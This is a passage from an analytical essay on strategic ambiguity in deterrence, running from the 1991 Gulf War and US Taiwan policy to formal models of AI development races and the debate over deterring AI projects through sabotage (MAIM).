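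In person, Baker was more specific about one of the three. He told Aziz that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, the United States would aim to remove the Iraqi regime as well as free Kuwait. He avoided the words "nuclear weapons", but later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that Iraq might face them. Sagan notes that Iraq's minutes of the meeting closely match Baker's account, so the warning reached Iraq's government even though the letter did not.

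Bush had decided the previous month not to use nuclear weapons, even in reply to a chemical or biological attack. He and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, wrote in their memoirs that it was bad practice to threaten something they did not intend to do. They also saw no reason to tell Iraq about the decision, since uncertainty might help deter it, and so Bush gained some of the benefit of a bluff without making a false claim.

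Some Iraqi officials later said the threat had worked. Wafic al-Samarrai, the head of military intelligence, recalled telling Saddam that the Americans would answer a chemical attack with nuclear weapons. In 1995 other officials gave UN inspectors a similar reason for not using Iraq's biological warheads. Sagan points out that both stories suited the regime. Saddam could win sympathy abroad as the victim of nuclear threats, and at home he would look better saving Iraqis from nuclear attack than backing down to stay in power.

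Iraq also committed two of the three acts that Bush's letter had warned against. Saddam ordered terrorist attacks on American targets, and Iraqi forces set fires throughout Kuwait's oil fields. Iraq avoided the third act, for which Baker had threatened a specific punishment, the loss of the regime. American officials had also hinted at nuclear retaliation for that act, so we cannot tell whether the clear threat or the vague one deterred Iraq, if either did.

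Saddam feared American nuclear weapons before he received any warning. A month before he invaded Kuwait, he told his advisers that the Americans or the British would use atomic weapons against him if the fighting went badly for them, according to Iddon in *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War*. He added that he would then have to use his chemical and biological weapons. The hints in January may therefore have added little to what he already believed.

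That fear led Saddam to authorise a special military unit in advance to use chemical and biological weapons if a nuclear attack struck Baghdad, according to evidence Sagan cites. The arrangement left something to chance in Schelling's sense, because a false report that Baghdad had been destroyed could have led officers to fire. Vague nuclear threats meant to prevent a chemical attack could therefore have made an accidental one more likely.

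### How a threat can trap the side that makes it

Sagan's main objection to calculated ambiguity is that even a vague threat can bind the leader who makes it, a danger he calls the "commitment trap". He lists five things that make a threat credible:

- the interests at stake
- the likely cost of counter-retaliation
- the leader's general reputation
- the legitimacy of the response
- the damage to a leader's reputation, at home and abroad, from failing to act on the threat

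A leader's statements in a crisis should change only the last of these, because a rival can estimate the other four in advance and knows that leaders have reasons to exaggerate. A threat therefore deters by giving the leader a stronger reason to carry it out.

A nuclear threat meant to deter chemical attacks can make nuclear use more likely, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose that, without a threat, an enemy would use chemical weapons in 10 per cent of wars, and the United States would respond with nuclear weapons in 5 per cent of those cases. The probability of nuclear use in a war is then 0.5 per cent. If a threat halves the chance of a chemical attack but raises the chance of a nuclear response to 50 per cent, the probability of nuclear use rises to 2.5 per cent. To make nuclear use less likely than it was without the threat, the threat would have to reduce the chance of a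 chemical attack below 1 per cent.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is Sagan's main historical example. That September, John F. Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba, and that the United States "would act". Soviet leaders had already decided to send the missiles. When American intelligence found them in October, Kennedy told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." Because he had said the opposite, he thought doing nothing would increase the danger.

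Costlow replies that a deliberately vague and non-committal statement gives a president little reason to use nuclear weapons merely to keep America's word. The Cuban missile crisis partly supports both views. Kennedy's vague words made him feel that he had to respond, but they didn't commit him to a particular response. His staff drafted a speech announcing an air attack, but he chose a naval quarantine instead. A promise to bomb any missile site would have made that choice harder.

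The Gulf War offers Costlow more support. After Iraq burned the oil fields, Bush ended the war without removing Saddam. Because Bush had never said what the "terrible price" would be, nobody could easily show that he had failed to impose it. The same vagueness may explain why the warning did not protect the oil fields.

Sagan also doubts that a government can stay vague for long, because officials tend to say too much. In 1996 a Pentagon official named a particular nuclear bomb as the weapon of choice for destroying a suspected Libyan chemical plant. After protests, spokesmen denied that the Pentagon was considering any nuclear attack on the plant. Two years later the general in charge of American nuclear forces told reporters it was US policy that nuclear weapons "will be used" against rogue states that used weapons of mass destruction. A president who worries about how others read such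 remarks may feel bound by them without having approved them.

Future presidents also have a reason to be more explicit because the memoirs from 1991 revealed that Bush never intended to use nuclear weapons. A president who only hinted at using them might now seem to be repeating his bluff, so Sagan expects a future president to make a clearer threat and therefore be more tightly bound by it.

Sagan argues that the United States cannot have extra deterrence without extra commitment. This is true if rivals estimate the chance of retaliation correctly. An ambiguity-averse rival may overestimate it, which gives the threatening state some extra deterrence without extra commitment. Bush may have benefited from this in 1991, but a government could not count on it again once its former leaders had explained in print what they had really decided.

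### Pledging not to use nuclear weapons first

A no-first-use pledge is a promise to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. Sagan's *The Case for No First Use* supports such a pledge. In 2000, Sagan had proposed that the United States promise a prompt and devastating conventional, rather than nuclear, response to chemical and biological attacks. Supporters expect a rival to have less reason to use its own nuclear weapons early in a crisis if it no longer fears an American first strike.

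To test this, Costlow examined three nuclear pledges (by the Soviet Union, China and India) and a Soviet pledge on chemical weapons. He found almost none of the promised benefits, and concluded that the governments these pledges were meant to reassure never fully believed them. Officials and analysts in China and India still widely doubt the other country's pledge, even though both countries have had small arsenals and generally kept their weapons off alert, which would seem to make their pledges easier to believe. A rival that plans for the worst has no reason to abandon its most alarming estimate because of a promise that is easy to make and that it cannot check.

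This evidence is limited because, if a pledge kept a crisis calm, the benefit would be hard to observe. Rivals' disbelief also weakens Costlow's objection that a pledge would sacrifice deterrence, since a rival that did not believe the pledge would still fear a nuclear response.

Costlow's argument about allies is stronger. Japan, South Korea, Britain, France and Germany all objected when the Obama administration considered a more restrictive nuclear policy. An ally that fears abandonment may take seriously a pledge that an enemy dismisses as propaganda, because each is guarding against a different danger. Such a pledge could therefore reduce allies' confidence in the United States without reassuring its rivals.

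Another proposal would allow nuclear first use only to stop an attack that threatened the existence of the United States or an ally. Costlow objects that this would move the vagueness to the word "existential". If North Korea attacked Seoul, leaders might not know whether it meant to destroy the South Korean state until it was too late for a nuclear threat to help.

### Holding back both Beijing and Taipei

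A promise to defend an ally has to restrain the ally as well as its enemy. Benson traces American vagueness in the Taiwan Strait to 1954, when Communist China began shelling Quemoy, an island that Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government held near the mainland coast. In a treaty that year, the United States agreed to defend Taiwan, the nearby Pescadores, and any other territories the two governments might later agree on. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles called the approach "deterrence by uncertainty".

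Washington feared that a firm promise to defend the smaller islands would let Chiang draw the United States into a war with mainland China. The moral hazard in Stanca and Porcellacchia's model is that Taiwan would neglect its own defence, whereas Benson worries more that a protected ally will provoke its enemy in order to win concessions.

The obvious remedy is a conditional promise that applies only if the enemy starts the war. Benson finds that 139 of the 259 alliances meant to deter attacks on an ally between 1816 and 2000 were of this kind. Another 74 made unconditional promises, and 46 left it unclear whether the signatories had to fight. But a conditional promise works only if the protector can tell who started the fighting. That would have been difficult around Quemoy and the other offshore islands, where both sides carried out frequent small attacks.

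Schelling criticised the American position on Quemoy, arguing that a loophole an enemy can see makes a threat less credible. Benson replies that this overlooks the ally's role. If Beijing knows that Washington is also trying to restrain Taipei, it cannot safely take the loophole to mean that the United States would not fight. "Dual deterrence", a term Benson takes from Jervis, therefore depends on Beijing understanding why Washington is being vague.

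The present policy dates from 1979, when Washington recognised the government in Beijing and decided to end its defence treaty with Taiwan. That year Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which requires the United States to supply Taiwan with the arms it needs to defend itself and to maintain an American capacity to resist the use of force against the island. The act calls any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by other than peaceful means a matter of "grave concern", but leaves the president and Congress to decide how to respond, including whether to go to war.

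In the Harvard debate, advocates of a public commitment to defend Taiwan argued that a government deters less effectively if it leaves itself room to back down. They also thought that under a vague policy, American officials and voters might hesitate when a war began because they had never agreed on which interests were worth fighting for. If Washington moves forces into the area without saying why, Beijing may also mistake a precaution for the start of an attack.

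Opponents of a commitment replied that Beijing might respond to the announcement itself with a blockade or a nuclear threat. They also expected China to test the limits of any commitment. If the United States promised to defend Taiwan against an invasion, China might use a blockade or cyberattacks to cause great harm without obliging it to fight. Taiwan might do less for its own defence or move towards formal independence.

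One compromise would be for Washington to promise to defend Taiwan against an invasion and leave open how it would respond to a blockade. This would make the US response to the most dangerous act clear, but Taiwan might feel freer to provoke Beijing. Washington could say that its promise excluded wars that Taiwan provoked, though it would then have to judge quickly whether Taiwan had provoked one, as it would have had to do around Quemoy.

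### American policy on Taiwan in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration's December 2025 National Security Strategy made deterring a war over Taiwan a priority, ideally by keeping American forces stronger than China's. It also stated that Washington "does not support" attempts by China or Taiwan to change the status quo unilaterally (reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, 2025). According to the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Weekly Update, December 12, 2025* (2025), the Biden administration had said that it "opposed" such changes and had explicitly declined to support Taiwanese independence. The new wording was therefore softer on a Chinese use of force, but it also dropped a reassurance to Beijing about independence.

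In Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, asked Donald Trump directly whether he would defend Taiwan. Trump told reporters that he had declined to answer and that only he knew the answer, according to the Senate Democrats' *Transcript* (2026) of his remarks. If Trump does know, he differs from the owner of the urn in Sass's theory, who cannot know what it will produce. Beijing can try to work out Trump's intentions from his other remarks.

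On the same flight, Trump said that a war 9,500 miles away was the last thing the United States needed. He also said he had discussed arms sales to Taiwan with Xi in great detail. When a reporter reminded him that Ronald Reagan had promised in 1982 not to consult Beijing about such sales, he replied that the 1980s were a long time ago. These comments probably lowered Beijing's highest estimate of the chance that he would fight, while giving Taipei more reason to fear abandonment. Such signals make strategic ambiguity better at encouraging Taiwan to arm but worse at restraining China.

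In *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, July 2026), Jacques deLisle described the result of the year's meetings and visits as "unstrategic ambiguity", though he advised against expecting a major change in policy. Doubt created by a president's improvised remarks may have the same effect on a rival as deliberate doubt, but the government has less control over the direction of that effect.

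The second meeting, in Washington in September, did not resolve the dispute over Taiwan, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). The American envoy in Beijing said the next day that U.S. policy on Taiwan had not changed, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi talks* (2026). When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi told Trump that the United States must "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid "great turbulence" in relations, according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026). China's state news agency said Trump had told Xi that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026).

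As of that month, the United States still did not officially say whether it would fight for Taiwan (Wu and Lai, 2026, *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet*, Associated Press). Polls over the previous five years found Taiwan's public split about evenly on whether American soldiers would come, so the policy did keep people there in doubt. Taiwan also promised to raise defence spending to 5 per cent of its economic output. Dual deterrence is meant to produce that response, but Trump had also directly demanded higher spending.

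### Safe restraint and recognisable limits

These cases suggest that a vague threat can restrain a rival only if the rival believes that holding back will keep it safe and knows roughly which acts would put it in danger.

Baker's warning in 1991 gave Saddam a reason to hold back by tying the removal of his regime to the use of chemical or biological weapons. Later American statements were less reassuring. A 1995 report by the military command responsible for nuclear weapons called for ambiguity about "our response (or preemption)". In 1998 an unnamed official said that the United States would "obliterate Iraq" if Saddam tried to use such weapons. A rival that cannot tell a threat of retaliation from preparation for a first strike may see little benefit in waiting.

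The United States needs to reassure both Beijing and Taipei. When American leaders say that they do not support Taiwanese independence, they give Beijing reason to think that it can wait without losing the island for good. Participants in the Harvard debate warned that a formal promise to defend Taiwan could remove that hope and strengthen Chinese officials who want to use force. Taipei needs to know that avoiding provocation will not leave it undefended. Trump weakened that assurance when he said that a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan, which Congress had approved, could serve as a "negotiating chip" with Beijing.

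A threatened government can tolerate doubt about what the punishment would be more easily than doubt about which acts would bring it. Bush left the punishment vague but named the three acts. Both Beijing and Taipei know that a Chinese invasion or a formal Taiwanese declaration of independence would be extremely dangerous. It is much less clear what the United States would do about a partial blockade, or how China would respond to closer military cooperation between Taiwan and the United States.

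China has been active in this less certain area. In June 2026 its coast guard began patrolling off Taiwan's east coast, and an expert at Taiwan's Central Police University told Wu and Lai that more of China's exercises now rehearsed sealing off the island. American vagueness has not prevented these steps, although it is supposed to discourage acts just short of an invasion. The patrols do not prove that a clear commitment would work better, because China might take more such steps if Washington announced that it would fight only an invasion.

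Xi's threats are vague too. In May he warned that the two countries could "come into conflict" if the United States handled Taiwan "improperly". An American official could not tell whether the $14 billion package would count as improper. Trump had still not approved it by late November. The warning may have worked, but he also wanted to use the package in bargaining, and American factories were struggling to make enough missiles while the war against Iran used some of the same types. Threats against AI projects would raise the same problem, because a rival has to know which kinds of AI development are likely to provoke an attack.

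### What peace in the Taiwan Strait cannot show

China has not invaded Taiwan, but this does not show that strategic ambiguity deterred it. Benson acknowledges that the peace may be unrelated to the American commitment. An invasion would always have required crossing a defended strait, and Chinese leaders may have had other priorities or expected to gain the island peacefully. For much of the period, they may have had no plan for American policy to stop.

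Even a long peace is weak evidence that strategic ambiguity deterred China. Suppose that without any commitment from Washington, China would have had a 1 per cent chance of invading Taiwan each year. The chance of peace for the 47 years from 1979 to 2026 would then have been about 62 per cent. If strategic ambiguity halved the yearly risk, the chance would have been about 79 per cent, only about 1.3 times as high. A firm promise that halved the risk would have made peace just as likely.

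Comparing alliances would not easily solve this problem either. If leaders choose vague commitments when they fear being dragged into a war, as Benson argues, the allies in vague alliances will tend to be more reckless than those in firm ones. A higher rate of war among vague alliances could therefore be due to the allies rather than the wording, and a lower rate might mean only that the protectors had kept more control.

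Records of private deliberations would be better evidence, but the Iraqi case suggests they might not be enough. Historians can consult captured tapes, the testimony of Iraqi officials and the memoirs of the Americans who made the threat, but they still disagree about why Saddam did not use his chemical weapons. No comparable records of Chinese decisions about Taiwan are open. If they become available, the most useful would be from occasions when China's leaders considered an attack and decided against it, especially if they show what those leaders thought the United States would do.

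## Analyses of an AI race and of deterrence by sabotage

With no finished AI race to study, analysts have built models of races in which a careless winner causes a disaster, and have debated whether states could deter one another from racing by threatening sabotage. The models mostly concern hidden capability, while the debate about sabotage also involves vague threats.

### When developers know each other's progress

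*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

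A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e measures enmity, and at its maximum of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that skill affects the result more than cutting corners does. The teams maximise expected utility and know how nature assigns capabilities, so they face risk rather than ambiguity.

Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know no team's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know every team's. For two teams with maximum enmity, their formulas give these chances of disaster.

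| What the teams know | μ = 1 | μ = 2 | μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 33% | 8% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to it, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

Teams that know only their own capability take big risks when they are weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts corners on safety whenever the second team is close behind, however capable both are. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, e, up to a maximum of 1, so at maximum enmity a leader with a lead of 0.3 accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Close races are more common than races in which everyone is weak,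 particularly when μ is high.

At a lower enmity of e = 0.5, two teams are safer knowing each other's capabilities than knowing only their own until μ, the importance of skill, reaches about 1.67. The warning against openness therefore applies mainly to bitter rivals in races where skill matters a lot.

In this model, the team with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the other assumptions but studies two states and lets luck affect the result. A state whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 2, 65 per cent if m is 6 and 88 per cent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

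They prove that states that know nobody's capability are always at least as safe as states that know only their own. Whether making both capabilities public is safer than each state knowing only its own depends on m. In their main numerical case, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer when m is below 6 and less safe when it is above 6.

When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains little, so two states that know they are close can both be careful. With public knowledge, weak states also know that they are far behind and have little reason to gamble. But when small leads decide the race, two states that know they are close sacrifice safety to get in front. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technologies, also finds that a laggard will hold off using a risky technology until it catches up, provided that it is not very capable or the two sides are only moderately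 adversarial.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and high near the end. Openness would then be helpful early in an AI race and dangerous late in it, when governments will most want to know how far a rival has got. They also find that states take fewer precautions when the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, rather than only the winner's, because each state then gets less of the benefit of its own care.

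Their historical examples are less convincing than the mathematics. Sputnik publicly showed Americans that they were behind, and they launched their own satellite four months later. South Africa hid its nuclear programme, assembled its first weapon in 1979 and built five more by 1990 without setting off a race. Both cases fit the model, but the authors chose them to illustrate it, so they do not test it. The authors also suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous missile race by credibly disclosing how few missiles it had, but the United States kept building after satellites had revealed this.

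Neither model includes spying or a choice about what to reveal. The models therefore show how information affects a race, but not whether a government would gain by withholding it.

The maxmin rule, which neither paper considers, would weaken the case for secrecy. Suppose a leader with maximum enmity faces a laggard that takes no precautions, and the higher score always wins. The leader wins only if its safety level is below its lead, and it knows only that the lead is between 0.2 and 0.8. If it treats every value in that range as equally likely, its best safety level is 0.4. Under the maxmin rule, it chooses at most 0.2, because any higher level might lose the race.

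If the leader then learns its true lead, the first type may become more or less careful, but the pessimist won't become less careful. So a laggard's secrecy can make a pessimistic leader behave as though the race were close when it isn't. The rule gives the laggard no guidance, because in its worst case it cannot win and its choice of safety level makes no difference.

### Why waiting loses its value

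Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models the last stage of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of mental work that people can. Two risk-neutral players decide when to deploy it. The longer they spend on safety research, the higher the probability π that the system is safe. If it is safe, it is worth V to the player who deploys it first. If it isn't, each player loses D. Deployment also costs the first player an investment of I. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

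- πV − (1 − π)D − I for the player who deploys first
- −(1 − π)D for the other player

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player goes first or second, so it doesn't affect which of the two the player prefers. Suppose π is 0.5, V is 60, D is 100 and I is 10. Going first is then worth −30 and going second −50, so each player would rather go first, although both would get 0 if nobody deployed.

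With these numbers, going first is better than going second when V is above 20, but its expected payoff is positive only when V is above 120. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region" because players there deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. If D doubles to 200, the region extends from 20 to 220, so a worse catastrophe lowers the expected payoff of deploying without making either player more willing to wait.

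Tan argues that uncertainty about a rival's progress destroys much of the value of waiting. Waiting is normally valuable in a risky project because it gives a developer time to find mistakes. But a developer that doesn't know how close its rival is may lose the prize on any day it waits, and waiting does not protect it from the rival's mistakes.

The comparison assumes that if one player waits, the other will certainly deploy. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability p, and that otherwise nobody does. Waiting then has an expected payoff of −50p, so deploying is better only if p is above 0.6. If D is 200, the threshold rises to 0.8. A larger catastrophe therefore does deter a player who thinks the rival might hold back, and Tan's result that its size has no effect depends on treating the rival's deployment as certain. Tan contrasts his model, in which the players are already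 racing, with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, in which players choose whether to race at all. In the RAND model, restraint by both sides can last if the harm from a catastrophe is greater than the advantage of going first.

This extension also suggests that a player who thinks p is probably about 0.2, but cannot rule out a value close to 1, would wait under expected-value reasoning and deploy under the maxmin rule. Tan's players use expected-value reasoning, but his conclusion may describe pessimists better, since a pessimist would deploy if it could not rule out that the rival was about to do so.

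If the leader can confirm through reliable monitoring that its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, p falls to zero for that period. The leader can then ignore the race and deploy only if AGI is worth its full expected cost, which in the example means V must exceed 120. In the meantime, further safety research raises π.

When monitoring reveals a close race, Tan predicts a final sprint that he calls "breakout". A player that learns its rival is almost ready may deploy an unsafe system first to avoid losing everything. In the example, confirming that p is 0.9 would lead both pessimists and expected-value maximisers to deploy. Tan reaches these predictions by argument rather than from his equations, which have no term for what each player knows about the other. The predictions agree with Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that public knowledge is dangerous when the race is close and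 highly decisive.

Tan's remedy is to combine monitoring with a guaranteed share of the prize for the loser. With the original numbers, the loser would have to be guaranteed about 45 per cent of the value of a safe AGI for the players to wait as long as is best for them jointly. Such a guarantee is a form of assurance, and a winner could break its word, as the war-game facilitators warned.

### Deterrence by sabotage

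In Tan's model, the player who is behind can only deploy early or lose, but a real government could also try to stop the leader. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence based on this possibility, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It would deter a state from seeking dominance through superintelligence, which they define as AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. Rivals would threaten to sabotage the state's project through anything from covert interference with model training to physical attacks on data centres.

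The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power knows that the other would retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, however, the punishment comes before the feared event. A government must decide whether to strike based on what it thinks a rival is about to achieve, so it needs good information about the rival's progress.

The proposal's red line is clear in principle, since an aggressive bid to dominate through AI would provoke sabotage. The proposal also calls for states to keep talking, to build data centres away from cities, and to learn to tell destabilising projects from ordinary uses such as consumer services. But according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), it does not list everything that a government should watch. It stresses computing power, chips and data centres, which are fairly easy to see but may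 be poor guides to progress.

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed the problem in January 2025, when it released a model that had cost far less to develop than leading American ones. The release surprised senior American officials. DeepSeek attributed the low cost partly to better algorithms, so a spy who had only counted its chips would have underestimated the company. American analysts might also make the opposite mistake if they saw China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and took this for a bid for superintelligence.

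AI Frontiers describes three more difficulties. Progress may come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow, development is spread across many laboratories and sites, and a rival may not be able to tell whether spies are monitoring its work or stealing it. A government that fears sabotage also has a reason to make its programme look less advanced than it is, which can make it harder for rivals to know when to strike.

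A government can then strike too early, at a harmless project, or too late, after a rival has gained a decisive lead. AI Frontiers also describes a spiral in which each side fears that the other is about to attack and decides to attack first. In that case, even a state that stays well short of the line may be attacked, so MAIM would offer no assurance.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how ambiguity aversion would affect the decision. Suppose a government would lose 100 if a rival succeeded, and a strike would certainly prevent that but lead to a loss of 20 from retaliation. The strike is worthwhile if the chance that the rival is about to succeed is above 0.2. If the evidence only narrows that chance to between 0.02 and 0.3, a government that uses the midpoint, 0.16, waits, while one that follows the maxmin rule acts on the worst case, 0.3, and strikes.

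Now suppose the cost of retaliation is also uncertain, anywhere from 10 to 50. Striking could now lose as much as 50, and waiting at most 30, so the pessimist waits too. This reasoning goes beyond anything in the debate over MAIM. It implies that a state encourages a pessimistic rival to strike if it hides its AI progress, but can discourage a strike by being vague about how it would retaliate.

### What the reply to critics answers

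Other critics raise similar objections. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* accepts the proposal's account of the strategic situation but argues that states could not monitor its red lines and might not believe its threats. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford adds that a victim might not know who had attacked it, and that sabotage might not do enough damage to deter states.

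Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it is more useful to ask how to make those threats more stable. This fairly answers the view that rejecting MAIM would remove the danger of sabotage. It does less to address the problem of observation, because a government that is certain to consider a strike can still misjudge when to make one.

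In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides the argument for MAIM into three claims about artificial superintelligence (ASI). He treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops ASI | About 70% |
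| If so, China will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, will keep the United States from developing ASI alone.

Delaney lists the lack of clear red lines as a reason to doubt the second claim. A nuclear strike is a single unmistakable event, whereas the United States could add computing power little by little and never give China an obvious moment to act. Even a seemingly natural red line, such as AI beginning to speed up its own development, would be crossed gradually.

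He answers that strategic ambiguity can also deter. No public rule states what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would ever fire. China could also show what it won't tolerate by starting with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would leave time for talks before anything worse happened. The comparison with aircraft is weak in one respect, because both sides can see a plane cross a border on radar and only the response is in doubt. With AI, they may also disagree about whether anything has crossed a line.

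Delaney gives single estimates, which suit expected-value reasoning. The first two together put the chance of serious Chinese sabotage at 42 per cent. If American planners thought each estimate could be off by 15 percentage points in either direction, the chance would range from about 25 to 64 per cent, and planners following the maxmin rule would act on the higher figure. A vague Chinese threat would therefore restrain them more than Delaney's estimates imply, as long as they believed that holding back would keep them safe.

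That belief would depend partly on what China did with its own programme. Delaney expects that if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead itself, the United States would probably escalate. He thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown. It would be harder for the United States to reassure China, because once it had overwhelming power it might not keep a promise not to overthrow the Chinese government.

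For people who prefer MAIM to an American race for ASI, Delaney suggests that AI companies should stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what the companies are doing and sabotage them without missiles. This would reduce ambiguity about capabilities, but it would also make the technology easier to steal, for terrorist groups as well as governments.

### Doubts about the target

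Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, doubts that states can deter others from developing AI. A government making a threat has to convey what it forbids, which it cannot do if it can't describe the future system it fears or name reliable signs that a rival is close to having it. MAIM also rests on two uncertain assumptions, that there is a definite point at which a rival has the capability and that its armed forces will then use it effectively. And if everyone expects superintelligence to bring an enormous advantage, no threat may be frightening enough to deter them.

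Lonergan thinks a state might influence a rival by credibly threatening the power supplies, chips and data centres that advanced AI needs, but she considers it more feasible to deter particular uses of military AI. Great powers have largely failed to stop one another from developing and using malicious cyber tools, but have had more success in deterring specific attacks. A specific use also makes a clearer red line, because a government can recognise an attack on its power grid more easily than the training run that would make one possible.

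Another approach is to make losing the race less frightening. James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that AGI will not give any state a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons, so even a country with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear power. If he is right, the worst case behind both Tan's model and MAIM is exaggerated. In the same volume, Karl Mueller warns that leaders will act on what they believe about AGI, so a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could still lead to an attack.

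*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) therefore proposes making American AI more resilient, so that the country can withstand a rival's progress or an attack without having to win an all-out race. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Neither proposal depends on the maxmin rule, but the rule would strengthen the case for both. As in the hold-or-race example, a pessimistic government that would lose less if exploited can hold back without finding out what its rival is hiding.

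### Would a faster race end the ambiguity?

In her chapter of the same volume, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the ambiguity itself is the main danger. In her view, the riskiest period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments are unsure of one another's capabilities, intentions and limits. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development could be safer because it would shorten this period and give governments fewer chances to miscalculate.

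Kreps's proposal combines speed with openness. She assumes that governments and leading companies can observe one another's test results, the scale of their training runs and other signs of progress, even if the details of their models stay secret. She also expects that governments could use AGI, once it exists, to simulate a blockade or a round of sanctions and see how a rival might interpret each move, which would help them avoid some misunderstandings. She admits that a state that opens up while its rival does not could be at a disadvantage, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy.

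Most of the benefit in this argument comes from openness, and states could in principle be open without accelerating. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results also suggest that openness is most dangerous near the end of a decisive race, and acceleration would bring that stage closer. AGI might help a government predict a rival's reactions, but the rival's intentions could still change, and governments would have new hidden capabilities to worry about.

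Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in another chapter that rapid and unrestrained competition is what makes AI dangerous. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if other companies did. Outside testers often got days or weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes delayed releases for many months. Brundage grants that better testing procedures explain part of the change.

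Brundage expects similar haste among governments. Because AI has both civilian and military uses, rivals may assume the worst about each other's progress and aims. A state that thinks its nuclear deterrent is about to become useless could then feel compelled to attack first, even on incomplete information. Brundage does not use a formal model, but a maxmin planner would behave similarly. Military AI systems could also respond to one another so quickly that a conflict escalated before any leader understood what was happening, and earlier openness would not slow them down.

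The two also disagree about timing. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is right, the ambiguous period will be short even if no one deliberately speeds up, so there is much less reason to do so.

If Kreps's longer timetable is right, the choice depends on how much danger speed adds. Suppose the ambiguous period lasts 20 years and carries a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe each year. The total risk is then about 33 per cent. Shortening the period to 5 years would reduce that total only if the yearly risk stayed below about 7.8 per cent, nearly four times as high. Nobody knows how much acceleration would raise the yearly risk. A government that followed the maxmin rule would compare the highest risk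 it considered possible at each speed. Since no state has experience of a deliberate sprint to AGI, the range of possible risks is probably wider for a sprint. The government would then choose to go slowly, provided that it could also rule out a secret sprint by its rival.

Brundage thinks governments will be able to learn only part of what they need to know. They can already make informed estimates of how much computing power a rival has. They find it harder to tell who really controls a data centre in another country, what its machines are doing, or how good the algorithms running on them are.

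## What AI firms and governments keep unclear, and how rivals have reacted

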